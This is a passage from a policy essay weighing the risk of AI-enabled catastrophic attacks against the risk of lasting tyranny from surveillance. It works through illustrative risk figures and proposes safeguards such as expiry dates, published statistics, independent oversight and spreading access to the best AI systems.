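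The two sides disagree less about temporary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. That is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. The remaining dispute is about what happens if the time runs out before the defences are ready. A government would then have a strong reason to extend the restrictions, and could give the same reason at every later deadline.

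### Comparing tyranny with attack

A catastrophic attack could kill millions of people in months, while a lasting tyranny might kill fewer at first but deny freedom to everyone born under it. Dictatorships have usually ended through revolt, defeat, reform or a struggle over succession. Rulers could use AI to watch dissidents and replace disloyal soldiers, which could make several of these endings less likely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments might respond to terrorism with intense surveillance and by putting a "trusted minority" in charge of AI, and so make it easier for a permanent regime to take hold.

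Suppose that a catastrophic attack and lasting tyranny are equally bad, and that a permanent surveillance system holds the yearly risk of such an attack at 0.5% but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of such tyranny. The system's value then depends on how high the risk of attack would be without it. The table uses the yearly attack risks calculated earlier for a leaked model.

| Yearly attack risk without surveillance | Chance of a century with neither disaster, without surveillance | With surveillance |
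|---|---|---|
| 5% (attack impossible without AI) | under 1% | 37% |
| 1.1% (uplift at the top of the laboratory trial's range) | 32% | 37% |
| 0.68% (the trial's pooled estimate) | 51% | 37% |

With these invented figures, surveillance is clearly worthwhile in the first case, barely worthwhile in the second and harmful in the third. Someone who thinks tyranny is worse than an attack would need a larger benefit to accept surveillance. The choice therefore depends as much on the evidence about uplift as on any principle about liberty. The uplift measured in biology is closer to the third case, although the trial tested beginners using 2025 models.

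Other evidence is limited. Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who as of 2018 had found no strong trend in how much damage small groups do. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about AI that didn't exist then. Evidence on the risk of tyranny includes many examples of surveillance states, but none has had expert-level AI.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of would-be destroyers. This is more a hypothesis than a finding, since his main illustration is a character in a Cixin Liu novel whose persecution in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade Earth. A system that stops nine in ten attackers would still reduce the danger unless it made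 attempts ten times as common, but one that stops only a fifth would have no net benefit if attempts rose by a quarter.

An attack could itself lead to tyranny. Barak imagines an AI-assisted terrorist attack, well short of a catastrophe, after which a panicked American government restricts all new models to laboratories and national security, and China starts a secret programme in response. People who care most about liberty therefore have a reason to support modest prevention before an attack happens.

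Mistakes about surveillance are also hard to notice. If ten years pass without an attack, supporters can say the surveillance worked, and critics can say it was never needed. The officials who hold the secret evidence usually have an interest in saying it worked. Making surveillance temporary limits the harm if it turns out to be a mistake. If it carries a 0.5% risk of lasting tyranny each year, the total risk is about 1% over two years and 39% over a century.

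### Restrictions that can be undone

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard on surveillance powers, but legislators can extend it. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Congress gave American investigators wider powers to demand business records, set to expire at the end of 2005, and then renewed them several times. The National Security Agency secretly used these powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this in 2013, and Congress later curtailed the practice. The powers lapsed in 2020. Legislators can't judge a renewal properly unless someone outside the agency knows how it has used its powers.

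A law restricting AI could require the agency enforcing it to publish how many people it investigated, how many were innocent and what attacks it prevented. The law could also require new evidence for each renewal and end a restriction automatically once an equally capable open-weight model had been available for some months. A body with its own budget and technical staff should check the agency's figures, and people who lose access should be able to appeal to a court. Judges and legislators with security clearance could see secret evidence.

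Power is also easier to take back if nobody has a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Hadshar, in an interview with Qureshi, favours giving several branches of government access to the best systems. Each additional copy of the weights makes a leak more likely, so these parties should get monitored access to hosted models instead. A court or parliament with its own access could then test an agency's claims without the agency's help.

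Some measures are easier to reverse than others. A government can end the screening of DNA orders in a day, and a company can reopen access to a hosted model almost as quickly. Cameras in every home would remain after the law requiring them expired, and the next government would only need to switch them back on.
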